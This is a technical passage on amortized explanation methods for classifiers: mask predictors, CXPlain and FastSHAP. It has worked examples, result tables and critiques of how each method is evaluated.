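and lower is better. A crop that covers a quarter of the image with a probability of 0.8 scores $-1.39 + 0.22 = -1.16$, while the whole image with the same probability scores 0.22. Halving the area is worth as much as doubling the probability, until the crop falls below 5% of the image.

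The classifier gets unaltered pixels, with no fill and no fractional mask values. The mask determines only the position of the rectangle's four sides, so swirls along the rim of a cup could not reach the classifier. This makes the test cruder, because two masks of very different shape get the same score if they fit the same rectangle, and one stray speck in a corner can enlarge the crop considerably. Resizing ignores proportions, so a tall, narrow crop is stretched. The score also tests only whether the region is sufficient for the prediction, although the training loss puts a lot of weight on destroying the prediction.

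The second test was object localisation. Dabkowski and Gal thresholded each mask at 0.5, drew the tightest box around it and compared that box with boxes people had drawn around the object. An attempt counts as correct if the two boxes share more than half of the area they cover together. The results below are for GoogLeNet on the ImageNet validation set.

| Method | Localisation error | Crop score |
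|---|---|---|
| Boxes drawn by people | 0% | 0.284 |
| Mask predictor | 36.9% | 0.318 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 39.0% | 0.415 |
| Gradient | 41.7% | 0.451 |
| Mask optimised for each image | 43.1% | not reported |
| Box in the centre, half the image | 46.3% | 0.645 |
| Whole image | 59.7% | 1.366 |

This was a strong result in 2017 for a method trained without boxes. A network trained on boxes had an error of 34.3%. On the crop score, the gap of 0.034 between the mask predictor and the human boxes corresponds to a crop about 3.5% larger at the same probability. But the centred box shows how easy ImageNet photographs are, because GoogLeNet does no worse on average when half the image is removed. The box's score of 0.645 includes $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ for the area, which leaves an average $-\log p$ of 1.34, slightly better than the 1.37 for the whole image.

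Localisation measures agreement with boxes drawn by people rather than fidelity. Fong and Vedaldi, whose method produced the 43.1%, found that the face was enough for a Pekinese dog, the upper half for a truck, and the spoon for a plate of chocolate sauce. A box around the dog's face overlaps too little with a box around the whole dog to count as a correct localisation, so the test may account for part of their method's deficit.

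The protocol also gives the explainer the correct class, even for photographs that the classifier gets wrong, so an explainer that only outlines the named object would do well. Dabkowski and Gal's masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 look very similar. This may well be because the two classifiers rely on similar evidence, but two explainers with the same encoder would also produce similar masks if they had learned to outline objects.

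### A mask for every class in one pass

The 2017 explainer needs a separate pass for each class. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues trained a network that outputs masks for all classes at once (*What You See is What You Classify*, 2022). They tested it on VOC-2007, a collection of photographs that often show several of its 20 kinds of object, and on the larger COCO collection. They trained the explainer, a DeepLabV3 segmentation network, from scratch so that it would not use object outlines learned in earlier training.

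For each training photograph, Stalder and colleagues merge the masks of all classes present by taking the highest value at each pixel. If a photograph shows a dog and a person, the merged mask covers both. They merge the masks of the absent classes in the same way and penalise the area and roughness of the result, which serves the same purpose as the fake labels. As in the fake-label method, the class labels come from people and not from the classifier. Stalder and colleagues use human labels so that the explainer also learns masks for objects the classifier misses, and they assume that the classifier performs very well on its training data.

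Their most interesting change is to the destroying term. It no longer rewards a low probability for the removed class and instead rewards uncertainty about all classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \tilde p_c \log \tilde p_c,$$

where $\tilde p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ once the masked objects are gone. If the probabilities sum to 1 over 20 classes, this is 0 when the classifier is certain of one class and −0.15 when it has no preference. Take a photograph of a cat, and suppose that after the removal the classifier is certain it sees a dog. Dabkowski and Gal's term would be at its minimum, and this one would be at its maximum. The new term thus removes the incentive to push a class below chance with a pattern that resembles something else. It assumes, however, that a classifier with nothing to go on gives an even output, and black patches alone sent ResNet-50 towards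 "crossword puzzle" in the tests by Jain and colleagues.

The area term changed too. It still penalises the average mask value, but it also sets a minimum and a maximum size and adds an extra penalty outside that range. With ten pixels and limits of 20% and 50%, the extra penalty pushes the two highest mask values towards 1 and the five lowest towards 0, and doesn't affect the middle three. This lets mask size vary with object size. However, Stalder and colleagues dropped the safeguard of varying the fill. They multiply the photograph by the mask, which always gives the same fill.

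To compare the losses, they also trained their own network with Dabkowski and Gal's loss. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that the target model, VGG-16, assigned to the animal in the photograph.

| Animal in the photograph | Loss | No mask | Mask for that animal | Mask for the other animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Stalder and colleagues | 72.8 | 60.6 | 6.3 |
| Cat | Dabkowski and Gal | 72.8 | 72.6 | 59.2 |
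| Dog | Stalder and colleagues | 58.0 | 57.6 | 5.9 |
| Dog | Dabkowski and Gal | 58.0 | 61.2 | 57.6 |

With the 2017 loss, the "dog" mask on a photograph of a cat leaves the cat recognisable. With the new loss, the probability of "cat" falls to about 5%, which is chance level for 20 classes. The new loss is clearly better at separating classes, but the comparison is a little unfair. Stalder and colleagues tuned some of the old loss's settings and left others at their published values, and their network lacks the class selector input that made the 2017 masks specific to a class. The large, leaky masks they got with the old loss are also consistent with an area penalty that is too weak.

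Stalder and colleagues' other scores should be read with care, because an empty mask does well on them. One score compares the masks with human outlines of the objects, pixel by pixel. On VOC-2007 with VGG-16, the explainer's masks reached an accuracy of 74.6%, against 66.3% for an empty mask. On COCO, the empty mask did better than the explainer, with 70.4% against 69.9% for VGG-16 and 65.3% for ResNet-50. Stalder and colleagues also adapted the crop score, using the mask's average value as the area and the masked photograph in place of the crop, so the mask's pattern can again affect the result. On VOC-2007 with VGG-16, an empty mask scores −0.85 on this version, close to the −0.98 of the human outlines and better than RISE at −0.82. It scores this well because an area of zero counts as 5%, which adds −3.0 to the score and outweighs the low probability.

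Some of the masks are more informative than these averages. For the class "train", every method in the comparison included the tracks in its mask. Most photographs of trains in the training set show tracks, so the classifier has probably learned to use them.

### Mask predictors of 2025 and 2026

*P-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2025) leaves out the destroying term. Its loss rewards the classifier's confidence in the kept region and penalises the mask's area and roughness. It explains the class that the target model predicts, which suits the study of errors better than explaining a human label. The area penalty applies to the mask for that class and to masks for other classes drawn at random. The explainer builds its masks from the features of a small frozen classifier, ResNet-18. Multiplying the photograph by the mask fills the removed regions with a constant, as in the 2022 method.

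The P-TAME researchers chose the weights of the loss by training the explainer 20 times and scoring it on removal tests with 2,000 validation photographs, then reported the same kinds of score on 2,000 others. On ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, keeping only the 15% of pixels ranked most important reduced the classifier's confidence less with P-TAME than with any other method. But when the most important pixels were removed first, P-TAME did worse than Grad-CAM on all three classifiers. On the transformer, an average of 33.9% of predictions stayed the same after the removal, against 27.7% for Grad-CAM (lower is better).

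The missing destroying term may not explain this result, because T-TAME, an earlier method by the same group, trains in a similar way and beats Grad-CAM on this test for all three classifiers. Ntrougkas and colleagues attribute the result to the finer masks, since ordering 3,136 values correctly is harder than ordering 49. The features also matter. With ResNet-50 as the target, masking raised the classifier's confidence in 38% to 54% of photographs, depending on which network supplied the features.

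The P-TAME paper also randomised the target model's layers and found that the explanations changed sharply, as they should. But once trained, P-TAME uses the target model only to determine which class to explain. Unless the explainer is retrained for each randomised network, the changes may mostly reflect a different predicted class.

The same experiments show that optimising a map for confidence can leave it poor by another measure. Opti-CAM adjusts a map separately for each image to maximise the classifier's confidence. For the transformer, it raised confidence above the original level on 98% of photographs, but it came last on the test that removes the top pixels, which left 47.6% of predictions unchanged.

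A loss that rewards confidence without limit can also produce an explanation for a more confident prediction than the classifier made. In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) show an image of a dog to which ResNet-18 gives a probability of 0.26. Keeping only about 5% of the pixels raises this to 0.53. They attribute the rise to the missing background, but a region that doubles the confidence leaves out whatever made the classifier doubtful. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) instead penalise any increase or decrease from the original output when the image is masked. Neither method is amortized. The first trains a new mask network for every image, and the second takes 2,000 optimisation steps per image.

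Other recent losses vary the same components. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) keeps the classifier frozen and replaces the area penalty with a penalty on the mask's entropy to get sharper maps. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) combines classification losses on the masked and unmasked images. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, by Żołna, Geras and Cho, trains a classifier alongside the mask predictor.

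Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, applied the 2022 loss to sequences of tokens. A token can't be partly shown to a model, so they multiply each token's vector by its mask value. Their target model assigns stretches of DNA to one of 1,878 genera, averaging over all tokens before classifying. A fully masked sequence did not give the even output that the entropy term relies on, so they had to apply the mask a second time, just before the averaging.

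The explainer's masks reduced the target model's accuracy on genera only slightly, from 71.7% to 69.9%. Two thirds of the mask values were above 0.5, and few of the rest were close to zero. When Berman and colleagues rounded every value to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to 40.9%. The partly masked tokens were evidently still contributing, so a low mask value does not mean that a token is irrelevant to this model.

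They also cut each sequence wherever the rounded mask changed value and classified the pieces separately. This test resembles Dabkowski and Gal's crop because no masked tokens remain. Accuracy was 36.3% on the pieces marked as relevant and 9.6% on the others. Since accuracy stayed low without masked tokens, lost evidence probably explains most of the drop. But short pieces are harder to classify anyway, and the zeros may still account for some of the drop.

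## Training on the effect of removing one feature at a time

CXPlain, the regression explainer that Schwab and Karlen introduced in 2019, learns from a fixed series of experiments, whereas a mask predictor learns from masks that it produces itself. Schwab and Karlen remove each feature of each training input in turn, record how much the target model's loss rises, and train a second network to predict those rises from the input. Unlike training a mask predictor, this needs no gradients from the target, so they could also use it to explain a random forest of 64 decision trees that labelled Twitter messages as positive or negative.

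### From losses to importances

The loss measures how far the target's output is from the correct label $y$. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is $-\log$ of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For every feature $i$ of an input $x$, Schwab and Karlen compute the increase

$$\Delta_i = L\big(y, f(x_{\setminus i})\big) - L\big(y, f(x)\big),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$. They suggest setting the feature to zero, if zero has no special meaning in the data, or to its average over the dataset. In the Twitter messages they simply deleted the word. They then divide each increase by the total:

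$$\omega_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j \Delta_j}.$$

Suppose the loss is 0.2 with all three features present, and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 after removing each in turn. The increases are 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Dividing each by their sum, 0.9, gives importances of 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

The explainer has to reproduce these importances. Its last layer is a softmax, which makes its scores $\hat a_i$ positive and makes them sum to 1. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_i \omega_i \log(\omega_i/\hat a_i)$, averaged over the training inputs. This objective compares two distributions, so it depends on the normalisation step, as *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) points out. If the explainer outputs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the example, the divergence is

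$$0.67 \log\frac{0.67}{0.5} + 0.33 \log\frac{0.33}{0.3} \approx 0.23.$$

The third feature adds nothing to the sum directly. The explainer's loss is above zero because the 0.2 it gave to that feature is missing from the other two.

Dividing by the total also discards the size of the effects. Increases of 0.6 and 0.3 give the same importances as increases of 0.006 and 0.003, and the two inputs count equally in training, although the ratios in the second case could be mostly noise. CXPlain therefore gives schooling's share of the total effect, but not how much schooling added to a person's estimated probability of a high income.

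### The cost of the training targets

Computing the importances for an input with $p$ features takes $p+1$ runs of the target, one with every feature present and one with each feature removed, so $N$ training inputs take $N(p+1)$ runs. Removing the pixels of a single 224 × 224 image one by one would take 50,177 runs. Schwab and Karlen group the pixels into 16 × 16 blocks, which reduces this to 196 features and 197 runs. For the 28 × 28 images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they use 2 × 2 blocks, which also gives 196 features. Grouping also helps because removing a single pixel from a large image rarely changes the output much.

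After the targets were computed, training the explainer on a computer with one graphics card took 499 seconds for the digits and 372 seconds for a task with ImageNet photographs.

One of the reviewers whose reports NeurIPS (2019) published alongside the paper asked why anyone should train a network when 197 runs give the answer exactly. Schwab and Karlen agree that the explainer is unnecessary when the correct labels are at hand, as they are during model development. Once the model is in use, the labels are usually missing, and the trained explainer doesn't need them. Training an explainer saves less time here than it does for methods that sample thousands of subsets, and for the census table, with 12 features, the explainer would replace only 13 runs. Another reviewer thought that people mostly want explanations of a model's failures. Failures are rare enough to explain by direct computation,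 and a trained explainer is hard to trust on them.

### Redundant features

Suppose two features are copies of each other and the model can rely on either one. The loss is 0.2 with both present, and it stays at 0.2 when either is removed, because the other still carries the information. Both increases in loss are zero, and so is their total, which leaves $\omega_i = 0/0$. Removing both at once might raise the loss to 0.8, but CXPlain removes only one feature at a time.

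Adding a weak third feature avoids the division by zero but gives a worse answer. If removing that feature raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.21, the normalized importances are 0, 0 and 1, so the explainer learns to give all the credit to the feature that matters least.

Exact copies are rare, but photographs often contain partial ones, such as the seals in Dabkowski and Gal's picture. Covering one seal's face with a single block would probably raise the loss very little, so CXPlain would assign that block little importance in absolute terms, and whichever block happened to raise the loss slightly more would rank highest. Larger blocks help only when the copies are close together.

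Features that work only in combination cause less trouble. Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2018), who introduced the objective in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, point out that two such features get equal credit. Removing either one destroys the whole benefit, so each is credited with the full increase in error. But this counts the benefit twice. If a third feature is worth as much alone as the pair is together, each of the three gets a third of the credit, so the pair gets two thirds.

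A NeurIPS reviewer objected that masking features one at a time essentially assumes their contributions add up, and called this an extreme approximation. Shapley values relax the assumption and would split the credit between the two copies.

### When a removal lowers the loss

The paper describes the importances as lying between 0 and 1, but its formula doesn't guarantee this. If removing the third feature in the first example lowers the loss from 0.2 to 0.1, the increases become 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, and the importances become 0.75, 0.375 and −0.125. These still sum to 1, but computing the divergence would require the logarithm of a negative number. The total can also be negative. With two features and increases of 0.1 and −0.3, the formula gives importances of −0.5 and 1.5, so the feature that harms the prediction gets the higher importance.

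Neither the paper nor the README of Schwab and Karlen's published code gives a rule for negative increases or for a total of zero. Any implementation has to handle both cases, and the choice of rule affects the result. In the three-feature example, setting negative increases to zero gives 0.67, 0.33 and 0, while taking absolute values gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Raising every increase to at least a tiny positive number would handle both cases. It would give the two redundant copies 0.5 each, which looks right, but if an irrelevant feature were added, it would get the same score as the copies.

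The increase in loss can be negative when the target model is wrong. Suppose a person in the census data earns less than 50,000 dollars, but the model gives a probability of 0.8 that they earn more. The correct answer has a probability of 0.2, so the loss is 1.61. If masking schooling lowers the model's estimate to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. Schooling strongly influenced the prediction, but its increase is −0.92, so setting negative values to zero would remove it from the explanation.

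This happens because CXPlain measures how a feature affects the model's accuracy rather than its output. If the label were the model's own prediction instead, masking schooling in the example would raise the loss from 0.22 to 0.69, and CXPlain would credit schooling for the prediction it helped produce. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that, with the true label, pixels that move a classifier from one wrong class to another get no importance as long as the error stays the same.

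The trained explainer receives only the input, not the label or the target's output, so its scores for the misclassified person will tend to reflect similar people in the training data. The target may have classified most of those people correctly, in which case the explanation could look sensible without showing why the target misclassified this person.

### What "causal" means here

CXPlain is short for "causal explanations". It uses the economist Clive Granger's definition of causality, in which $x$ causes $y$ if we can predict $y$ better with all available information than with all of it except $x$. The definition assumes that the available variables include every relevant one and that $x$ comes before $y$. Observational data generally can't confirm either assumption. Schwab and Karlen argue that both hold for a trained model, since its inputs always precede its output and, on deterministic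 hardware and software, nothing else influences the output.

The CXPlain paper makes clear that it uses "causal" in a limited sense. A high score for schooling means that schooling improved this model's predictions, which is no evidence that education raises income. Even so, two of the reviewers found the term confusing. One expected a causal model of the kind associated with Judea Pearl, and the other worried that readers would take the scores as predictions of what happens when a feature's value changes. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* concludes that CXPlain is causal in the same sense as every other method that removes features, which seems right.

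The 2018 version was closer to Granger's definition. For each group of features, Schwab and colleagues trained an extra predictor on the information from all the other groups, and used its error as the error without that group. Such a predictor has learned to work without the missing features, although this would not help with redundancy, since a predictor trained without one copy of a feature can use the other. But the design required a special network that made the predictions and produced the importances together, which reduced its accuracy. In a test that classified cancers from the activity of 100 genes, its error rate was 2.16%, against 1.10% for an ordinary network.

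CXPlain can explain an existing model because it runs that model, unchanged, on masked inputs. The rise in loss therefore also includes the model's response to the fill. This distortion is probably milder than with the large masks of a mask predictor, since one block of 196 is only half a per cent of the image.

### The original experiments

Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain on two pairs of classes. A ResNet-20 classifier distinguished handwritten 8s from 3s with 99.85% accuracy, and a ResNet-32 distinguished gorillas from zebras in ImageNet photographs with 96.73% accuracy. For 100 test images in each task, they masked the pixels that an attribution ranked highest, the top 10% for digits and the top 30% for photographs. They measured the fall in the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the classifier's output. For example, if masking lowers $p$ from 0.99 to 0.40, the log odds fall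 by 5.0, from 4.6 to −0.4.

On the digits, CXPlain with a U-Net explainer was competitive with the best alternative, DeepSHAP, a fast method that uses gradients inside the network. The U-Net version was also significantly better than CXPlain with a plain multilayer network. On the photographs, it significantly outperformed LIME, the strongest competitor. It took about as long per image as the gradient methods and much less time than LIME and SHAP, for which Schwab and Karlen used 10,000 perturbed samples per image.

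This is good evidence that a network can learn the effects of single removals and predict them for new images, but weaker evidence that CXPlain explains the classifiers better than LIME does, because the test is so close to what CXPlain learned. CXPlain is trained on the change in a classifier's loss when one block is masked and the classifier is left unchanged. The test masks about 20 or 59 blocks of the same kind and measures the change in the same classifier's log odds. When blocks are masked one at a time in a correctly classified image, the two measures rank them in the same order, since both depend only on how far the probability of the correct class falls. In a separate experiment on the uncertainty of CXPlain's scores, Schwab and Karlen treat the ranking by log odds as the true one.

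A NeurIPS reviewer suspected that the test would bias the comparison because it was closer to CXPlain's training loss than to the other methods' objectives. A 2018 result from Schwab and colleagues supports this. Versions of their model with lower error on the training objective also did better at masking 8s. They took this as a sign that the objective predicts the quality of an explanation, but the same result would appear if the objective and the test measured nearly the same thing. Using a model trained on masked inputs would make the test more independent.

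The way Schwab and Karlen put all methods on one scale may also have worsened the competitors' results. They replaced every score with its absolute value before normalising. This doesn't affect CXPlain's scores, which are never negative, but LIME and SHAP give negative scores to evidence against a class. If the ranking used the absolute values, a block with a score of −0.3 would come before one with +0.2, and masking it would tend to raise the class probability, which masking is meant to lower in this test.

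The fill value also matters, and its effect differs between the two tasks. With zero fill, the default in Schwab and Karlen's code, masking a digit turns ink into black background. An 8 without its left-hand strokes looks like a 3, so the masked image is close to the classifier's training images. The blank left side of a 3 also distinguishes it from an 8, but writing zeros over blank background changes nothing, so this evidence can never receive any attribution. In the photographs, a black block over a black gorilla may remove less than one over a zebra's stripes.

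Schwab and Karlen also compare the maps by eye. In one photograph of a gorilla, LIME and SHAP gave considerable importance to the wall behind the animal, while CXPlain concentrated almost entirely on the gorilla. They suggest this is because the training objective strongly penalises scores outside the important regions. The redundancy problem is another possible explanation, though less favourable to CXPlain. Covering one block of wall leaves the rest visible, so the loss hardly changes and every block of wall gets a target near zero, even if the classifier relies on the wall as a whole.

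## Training a network to predict Shapley values

CXPlain removes one feature at a time, so it can give a score of zero to both of two features that carry the same information. Shapley values avoid this by measuring what a feature adds to every possible subset of the others. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a profit among players who earned it together. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as the players and the value function $v(S)$, the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, as the profit that the group $S$ would earn. With $d$ features, feature $i$ gets

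$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \not\ni i}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The term in square brackets is what feature $i$ adds to one subset. The binomial coefficient is the number of subsets of that size that exclude feature $i$, so the formula averages the contributions within each size and then averages over the $d$ sizes.

A model with two features might output 0.1 when both are missing, 0.6 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 0.9 with both.

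| Feature | Added to nothing | Added to the other feature | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Game theorists call this property efficiency. On their own, the features add 0.5 and 0.2. The remaining 0.1 appears only when both are present, so each gets half of it. Removing one feature at a time from the full input would give them 0.6 and 0.3, which counts that 0.1 twice.

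Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy all four of these properties: the scores sum to the value with all features minus the value with none (efficiency), features that contribute equally get equal scores, a feature that never changes the value gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores. Shapley values have these properties for any value function, so the properties don't help in choosing between marginal and conditional removal.

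### The same scores from a least-squares fit

The formula needs the output for all $2^d$ subsets. Charnes and colleagues published an equivalent definition in 1988 that is easier to approximate. It looks for the scores whose sums best predict the effect of showing the model a subset of features:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{S\sim p}\Big[\big(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\big)^2\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^d \phi_i = v(\text{all}) - v(\emptyset).$$

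The subsets come from a distribution called the Shapley kernel,

$$p(S)\propto\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

which leaves out the empty and the full set. It favours very small and very large subsets. With the 12 features of the census table, 36% of draws have just one feature present or just one missing, and only 5.5% have exactly six present.

In the two-feature game, only two subsets qualify, and they have equal weight. The loss is

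$$\tfrac12(0.5-\phi_1)^2+\tfrac12(0.2-\phi_2)^2.$$

Without the constraint, the best scores are 0.5 and 0.2. They add up to 0.7, which is 0.1 too little. Adding half of the missing 0.1 to each score gives 0.55 and 0.25, the same values the formula gives.

Spreading the gap equally works for any number of features, because the kernel treats them all alike. If each score moves away from the unconstrained optimum by $e_i$, the expected loss rises by

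$$a\sum_i e_i^2 + b\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big)^2,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend only on $d$. Closing the gap fixes the sum of the $e_i$, and with it the second term. The first term is then smallest when all the $e_i$ are equal.

KernelSHAP draws a sample of subsets and solves this least-squares problem, starting again for every input.

### How FastSHAP trains its explainer

Jethani and colleagues use the same squared error to train a network. The scores become the network's output $\phi(x,y;\theta)$ for an input $x$ and a class $y$, and the loss averages over inputs, classes and subsets:

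$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S\sim p}\Big[\big(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\emptyset)-\textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\big)^2\Big].$$

In its simplest form, one training step goes as follows.

1. Draw an input and a class at random, and a subset $S$ from the Shapley kernel.
2. Run the explainer on the complete input to get its scores.
3. Compute how far the sum of the scores falls short of $v(\text{all})-v(\emptyset)$, and add an equal share of this efficiency gap to every score.
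4. Measure $v(S)$, usually with the surrogate model, and compare $v(S)-v(\emptyset)$ with the sum of the corrected scores in $S$.
5. Change the explainer's parameters slightly to reduce the squared difference.

Suppose the explainer outputs 0.40 and 0.30 in the two-feature game. They should sum to 0.80, so the correction raises them to 0.45 and 0.35. If $S$ contains only the first feature, the measured effect is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.0025. If it contains only the second, the measured effect is 0.2 and the squared error is 0.0225. In both cases, the gradient step raises the first score and lowers the second, moving both towards their correct values.

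The gradient passes only through the explainer, so the explained model just has to supply outputs. The models explained for the census table and a table of company bankruptcies were collections of decision trees. Like other regression explainers, FastSHAP does not influence which subsets are sampled.

Training on a single subset can move the explainer away from the correct scores. Suppose it already outputs the exact values of 0.55 and 0.25. Training on the subset with only the first feature would still lower the first score towards 0.5. Training on the subset with only the second feature would lower the second score towards 0.2 and, because the sum is fixed, raise the first towards 0.6. These changes cancel if training uses both subsets in the same step, so paired sampling uses every subset together with its complement. On all four tabular datasets that Jethani and colleagues tried, pairing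 made the explainer more accurate for the same number of subsets. They also drew 32 to 64 subsets for each input and computed the loss for all classes at once, which makes the gradient less noisy.

### Why the best explainer outputs exact Shapley values

For any one input and class, minimising the expected loss under the constraint is the least-squares problem above, and Shapley values are its only solution. An explainer that minimises the loss for each input therefore outputs that input's Shapley values.

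This assumes unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a network that can express the answer. A large enough network can approximate the Shapley values as closely as desired if they change continuously with the input, which they do when the value function is a continuous neural surrogate. The result covers only inputs from the training distribution, so it gives no guarantee for unusual inputs, which someone might particularly want explained.

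The loss also can't reach zero. In the two-feature game, even the exact Shapley values miss each measured effect by 0.05, because a sum of separate scores can't represent effects that the features have only in combination. A trained explainer's loss includes both this unavoidable error and the explainer's own errors, so checking the scores' accuracy requires computing Shapley values for some inputs by a slower method.

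The proof also assumes that the scores are efficient. Jethani and colleagues show that the correction never moves the scores further from the true Shapley values. In the example, it reduces the squared distance from 0.025 to 0.020. They also tried leaving the correction out, applying it only after training, and adding a penalty on the efficiency gap. The table gives the distance from the true Shapley values, so lower is better.

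| Efficiency correction | Census | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| During and after training | 0.0229 | 0.0295 |
| Only after training | 0.0406 | 0.0407 |
| Never | 0.0501 | 0.0408 |

Correcting the scores only after training left the error nearly twice as large on the census data, even though spreading the gap equally over the unconstrained optimum gives the exact answer in theory. The expression $a\sum e_i^2+b(\sum e_i)^2$ suggests why. With 12 features, $a$ is about 0.17 and $b$ about 0.33. If every score is 0.01 too high, the loss rises by 0.0050, but if half are 0.01 too high and half 0.01 too low, it rises by only 0.0002. Without the correction, training therefore works mainly on the sum of the scores and much less on how to divide it. With the 96 features of the bankruptcy data, the imbalance grows from a factor of 25 to nearly 400. Correcting the sum after training hardly helped there,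 so the sum was evidently about right already, which fits this explanation. The penalty puts even more weight on the sum and, as expected, made the results worse in nearly every comparison.

For images, Jethani and colleagues dropped both the correction and the penalty, and found that the explanations were still of high quality. Even a perfect explainer would then output the unconstrained fit, the equivalent of 0.5 and 0.2 in the example, instead of Shapley values. These scores differ from the Shapley values by the same amount for every feature, so the ranking is unchanged. Tests that use only the ranking of the pixels, such as deletion curves, would not detect the omission.

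### How close the scores come on tables

In the tabular experiments, Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP's estimates with Shapley values computed by running KernelSHAP until it converged. Besides the census and bankruptcy data, they used 60 features of online news articles to predict whether an article would be shared more often than the median. For each of the three datasets, the table below shows how many times the sampling methods had to evaluate the value function per explanation to match the accuracy of one pass through the explainer.

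| Method | Evaluations per explanation |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with paired subsets | 250–1,000 |
| Random orderings of the features | 300–1,000 |
| Random orderings in balanced pairs | 200–500 |

The best sampling method thus needs far fewer evaluations than the usual version of KernelSHAP, so comparing FastSHAP only with that version would exaggerate FastSHAP's advantage. For the census table, evaluating all 4,096 subsets would give the exact values. The explainer is more useful for the other two datasets, which have $2^{60}$ and $2^{96}$ subsets.

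On the bank marketing data, FastSHAP closely approximated the Shapley values for each of three removal methods. The sampling methods needed at least 200 evaluations, and sometimes nearly 1,000, to match its accuracy. Each comparison measures accuracy against the explainer's own value function, so if that function mostly reflects how a network responds to unusual replacements for removed features, an accurate explainer will reproduce those responses.

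Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, show how much the choice of value function matters when the type of explainer stays the same. They trained explainers with a FastSHAP-type loss for eight definitions of a missing feature, on five datasets about risks such as credit default and fraud. To check the explainers, they measured how often each one ranked the same feature first as a long run of KernelSHAP with the same definition. The two agreed in 90% of cases when zeros replaced the missing features and in 80% for marginal removal. Attributions from different definitions still disagreed, and the rankings from filling with zeros differed from those from data-based replacements such as marginal removal.

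Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the differences come from the definitions and not from approximation error. This is convincing for most of the eight. For conditional removal, however, the explainer agreed with KernelSHAP on the top feature in only 63% of cases, and for fills found by searching for inputs with a different prediction, in only 53%. Some of the disagreement involving these two could well be error. (Their version of conditional removal gives more weight to similar rows and uses no surrogate, so the 63% is no measure of FastSHAP with its default value function.)

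They also showed the attributions to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases in all. None of the eight definitions reliably improved the reviewers' decisions, but three of them, including conditional removal, made reviewers significantly more confident. Accurate Shapley values may still help an engineer debug a model, but these results are a reason not to assume that they help the person making the decision.

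### Training on noisy estimates

FastSHAP trains without computing any Shapley values. A more obvious approach is to estimate the Shapley values of many inputs beforehand and train a network to reproduce the estimates. These estimates don't have to be good, though for a long time the approach seemed to require too much computation because good estimates need thousands of evaluations each.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation*, provide a simple way to see this. They start from the observation that the common sampling methods all compute weighted sums of the outputs $v(S)$ and differ mainly in the weights and in how they draw the subsets. Their own method, SimSHAP, turns even one subset into an estimate for every feature:

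$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{v(\text{all})-v(\emptyset)}{d} + \begin{cases} \;\;\,\gamma\,(d-|S|)\,v(S) & \text{if } i \in S,\\ -\gamma\,|S|\,v(S) & \text{if } i\notin S.\end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant that depends only on $d$. A high output counts in favour of the features that are present and against those that are absent.

For two features $\gamma = 1$, so the game above gives these estimates.

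| Subset drawn | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |
| Second only | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Each estimate is wrong by 0.45 for both features, but their average gives the exact Shapley values. A network that must predict one number for labels of 1.0 and 0.1, which occur equally often, minimizes squared error by predicting their mean, 0.55.

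Covert and colleagues make the argument general and call the approach stochastic amortization. Let $\tilde a(b)$ be a noisy estimate of the right answer $a(b)$ for an input $b$. For any fixed input, the expected squared error of the network's output splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a(b;\theta)-\tilde a(b)\|^2 = \|a(b;\theta)-\mathbb{E}[\tilde a(b)]\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde a(b)-\mathbb{E}[\tilde a(b)]\|^2.$$

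The last term is the variance of the estimates. It does not contain $\theta$, so it doesn't affect which output is best. The first term is zero when the network outputs the average estimate, which is the true Shapley value if the estimates are unbiased. If they are biased, the network learns the wrong value however much data it gets. For example, if the labels in the two-feature game averaged 0.5 and 0.2, the network would learn those values.

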